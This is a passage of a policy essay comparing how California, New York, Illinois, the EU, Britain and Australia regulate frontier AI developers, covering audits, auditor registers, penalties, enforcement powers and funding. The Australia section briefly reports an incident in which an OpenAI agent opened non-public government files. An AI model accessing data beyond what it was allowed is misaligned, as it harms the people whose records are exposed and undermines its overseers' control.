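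The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit covered by the law without registering. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer a case to the Attorney General. Auditors will pay fees into a special fund, but CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) notes that the agency can spend the money only if the legislature appropriates it. The agency therefore still has to make a budget request every year.

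The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the register under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is between half and all of the federal testing centre's appropriation. If, hypothetically, 20 auditors signed up, each would have to pay $250,000 a year to cover the lower estimate. Few small auditors could afford that, so taxpayers will probably have to contribute.

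Demand for these auditors is another difficulty. As of July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could find no California law that required an independent audit of an AI system, although legislators had included the requirement in at least five bills and removed it from most of them. Opponents had argued that compulsory audits were premature because there were no recognised standards or qualified auditors. The two 2026 laws address that objection. They could prepare the way for compulsory audits or delay them until 2029.

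Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the bills, OpenAI only hours before Newsom signed them. The article also says that SB 813 creates a safety commission, but the bill had not included one since August. McNerney's office called the law a landmark, though it described the framework as voluntary. If reporters covering the subject don't notice that a commission has been removed, a legislator loses little credit by removing it.

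### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, but only once the legislature had agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's SB 53.

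The final law dropped the legislature's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of the law after Hochul settled its terms.

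New York's law goes further than California's by creating an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, receives incident reports within 72 hours and must publish a yearly assessment of large developers. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it already has lawyers and examiners who are used to dealing with rich companies. It recovers most of its costs by charging the firms it supervises. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, lists "fees and assessments" among developers' duties, so at least one state has begun to make developers pay for their own oversight. It is not yet clear how much money this will raise, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January 2027.

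Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which copies much of the other two laws but adds the audit requirement that California had dropped. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own safety framework, and describes any material deviations. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

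The auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, not whether its models are safe, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Developers pay for the inspection and the state does not have to hire testers, which must have helped the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with the same maximum penalties as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

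| Bill | What an earlier version contained | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yearly outside audit | No audit |
| California SB 813 | Commission with power to charge fees | Instructions to an existing agency |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors by 2027 | Register by 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, penalties up to $30 million | No ban, penalties up to $3 million |
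| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit | Yearly outside audit, from 2028 |

Peltzman's model predicts roughly this pattern, in which officials take the steps that please voters but stop before those that would hurt developers. The Illinois audit requirement is the main exception, but the largest developers had come to accept audits by the time it passed, so it may have faced little opposition. Anthropic's chief executive had even called for rules that would let regulators block a dangerous model, as they can ground an aircraft.

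### Party control, ambition and firms elsewhere

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. One-party control probably helps mostly by reducing the number of people who can stop a bill. It can't explain California's veto, because Democrats were also in charge there in 2024. The bills didn't divide the parties much either. SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to AnIntent (2026), which cites NBC News, and the Utah bill that the White House opposed had a Republican sponsor. But a Republican governor in 2026 had to consider the president's opposition, which Democrats could ignore or even advertise.

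Ambition for higher office is a plausible motive for several of the people involved. Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, as did Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* calls Governor JB Pritzker a potential presidential candidate, and people say the same of Newsom. But so many governors and state legislators have this ambition that it would be surprising if none of these did. McNerney is a counterexample, because he served 16 years in Congress before joining the state senate.

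Newsom's record is a better test of whether ambition matters than a list of ambitious people, because he was as ambitious in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, as in 2025, when he signed SB 53. SB 53 lacked the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement, and Newsom had by then received advice from a panel of experts he appointed after the veto. Ambition may explain why a politician wants to have signed an AI law, but not how strong a law he will sign. A weaker bill could serve him better if it earned him nearly as much praise and angered fewer donors.

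The third explanation is that states regulate when the costs fall on companies elsewhere. New York and Illinois can regulate developers that have few employees there because the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers can't realistically leave either, since Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

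California was the first state to act, even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and its budget depends heavily on taxes paid by people who get rich from technology shares. The explanation is therefore wrong in its simple form, which implies that California would have acted last.

Having AI developers at home might limit how far a state's law goes more than whether the state passes one. California, home to leading developers, passed a law but dropped the audit requirement, and in 2026 it made verification voluntary. Illinois, which has no leading developer, made audits compulsory. New York doesn't fit this pattern well, because few developers have their headquarters there, yet Governor Hochul cut the state's bill back to California's level. Timing could instead explain the Illinois law, which passed after OpenAI had changed its position on audits.

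California also has advantages that could outweigh the risk of offending its companies. Its legislators can hire staff who understand the industry, and its voters include many engineers who worry about AI, many of them in Wiener's district. A company with offices, employees and investors in San Francisco can't easily leave to avoid publishing a safety plan.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer of these models must document them and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

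The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its enforcement powers go well beyond those of any American state. The Commission can demand documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

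No fine or recall under these powers is publicly known so far. Four months would be very quick for either, because the Commission must first give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could be requesting documents without announcing it, so the lack of public cases is still weak evidence of whether it is willing to use its powers.

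The EU has meanwhile delayed another part of the law. Companies that make or use AI for sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, were due to meet strict "high-risk" duties in August 2026. They now have until December 2027, or August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The Commission argued that the technical standards weren't ready. The heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause in a public letter in July 2025.

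The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which fall on thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers. The rules for the most capable models fall mainly on a few American companies, and the EU let their enforcement begin on time. This is what one would expect if officials spare firms at home, but the missing standards would also explain the delay.

The officials who enforce the Act are not elected. National governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them, so voters cannot remove a commissioner over AI and a super PAC cannot attack one in a primary. The staff of the AI Office are civil servants. These officials lose little by confronting an American developer, and may gain a reputation in Brussels for being serious. They get no votes for preventing an accident, but few elected officials do either.

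National leaders are less insulated, and some have opposed binding rules when their own countries had a developer to protect. In late 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the largest models with codes of conduct that companies would write themselves. France had Mistral, then a promising start-up that lobbied against the rules, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments mostly failed, but the episode suggests that Europe's rules are strict partly because it has few leading developers, and that a successful European company could weaken them.

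Foreign governments can also put pressure on unelected officials not to enforce the law. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European technology rules. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from the United States because of his part in the EU's law on social media. A commissioner deciding whether to recall an American model would have to consider the concerns of colleagues in charge of trade, and perhaps the risk of being barred from the United States herself.

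### Britain's missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, the new Labour government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" for those companies, but it listed no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a law would come within a year, making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and giving the government's AI institute more independence.

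No such bill has appeared. Labour had won a very large majority, so the delay resulted from one or more choices by British ministers, not from a divided legislature.

One pressure was the change of president in Washington. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the government's public conduct is consistent with it. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. In September 2025 it celebrated a technology agreement with Washington, alongside some £31 billion in investment promised by American companies. Although Britain has few leading AI developers to protect, it wants such companies to put data centres there.

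Copyright was another obstacle. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over the use of books and music to train AI, with musicians such as Elton John supporting the rebels. Kyle then planned a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. Combining the two issues gave publishers, artists and every company that trains a model a reason to fight over the same bill. The Great American AI Act had similar problems in Congress.

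Ministers also have little incentive to make access to models compulsory because developers already give it to the British institute voluntarily. A minister who proposed such a law would take on a political fight for access the government mostly has. The law would help only when a company refused, and voters would see no difference until then. This gives a busy minister a fairly strong reason to put other work first, though it is a weak justification for leaving the public dependent on the companies' goodwill.

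Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a private member's bill to create an AI authority, which shows that drafting such a law was not hard. But private members' bills almost never become law without the government's support, and this one could not provide any money for the authority.

### Australia after an agent opened government files

An OpenAI agent opened non-public Australian government files, and a parliamentary hearing examined the incident. Such hearings can embarrass a company and bring out facts, but they can't appropriate money or create a regulator. No new funding or legal powers over AI developers are publicly known to have followed.

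Ministers announced Australia's new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding, in November 2025, before the hearing, so the hearing can't have prompted it. About a week later the government set aside its earlier plan for compulsory "guardrails" on high-risk AI and decided to rely mainly on existing laws. The Productivity Commission, its economic adviser, had recommended pausing that plan.

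Australian politicians have been willing to regulate American technology companies. In November 2024 Parliament barred children under 16 from having social media accounts and allowed fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep them out. The country's existing online safety regulator enforces the ban. Parents could see what social media did to their children, and many had told their stories publicly, whereas an AI agent reading files it shouldn't have read causes no deaths for families to speak about. Australia and Britain both have few leading AI developers, and neither has a binding law on them, so the lack of an industry to protect is evidently not enough to produce one.

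### Powers enacted, funded and used

| Government | Powers enacted | Money | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties | Low millions of dollars a year, by the legislature's estimate | A public complaint about OpenAI, no known penalty |
| California, 2026 laws | Approval and registration of auditors | No appropriation in SB 813; auditors' fees need one before the state can spend them | Deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
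| New York | Rules, incident reports, penalties | Office in an existing, fee-funded department | Begins in January 2027 |
| Illinois | As in New York, plus yearly audits | Developers pay the auditors | Begins in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
| European Union | Documents, testing, recall, large fines | EU budget | No known fine or recall |
| Britain | None specific to frontier developers | Well-funded institute | Voluntary tests |
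| Australia | None specific to frontier developers | A$29.9 million for an institute | One parliamentary hearing |

Only the EU has both substantial powers over AI developers and a substantial testing staff, and it has had them for four months. Britain has the best-funded testers but no such powers. The American states have some powers, but they employ hardly any testers.

These cases are too few to settle why governments act. All three American states had Democratic control and at least one politician who wanted higher office, so comparing them can't show whether either factor mattered, or which one. The states also weren't independent cases, because Illinois copied New York and California, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. The same companies lobbied in every capital, and two of them changed their positions over the period. Comparing only the states that passed a law also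 introduces selection bias, as does listing only the disasters that led to one.

Studying states that refused to pass frontier AI laws would be more informative. Democrats took full control of six more states in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Researchers could record every frontier AI bill introduced in 2027 in those states and in states where control is still divided, and compare each bill's first version with its last. If the newly Democratic states pass laws and the others don't, party control will look more important than it does now. Knowing how many of the new laws include funding would be just as useful.
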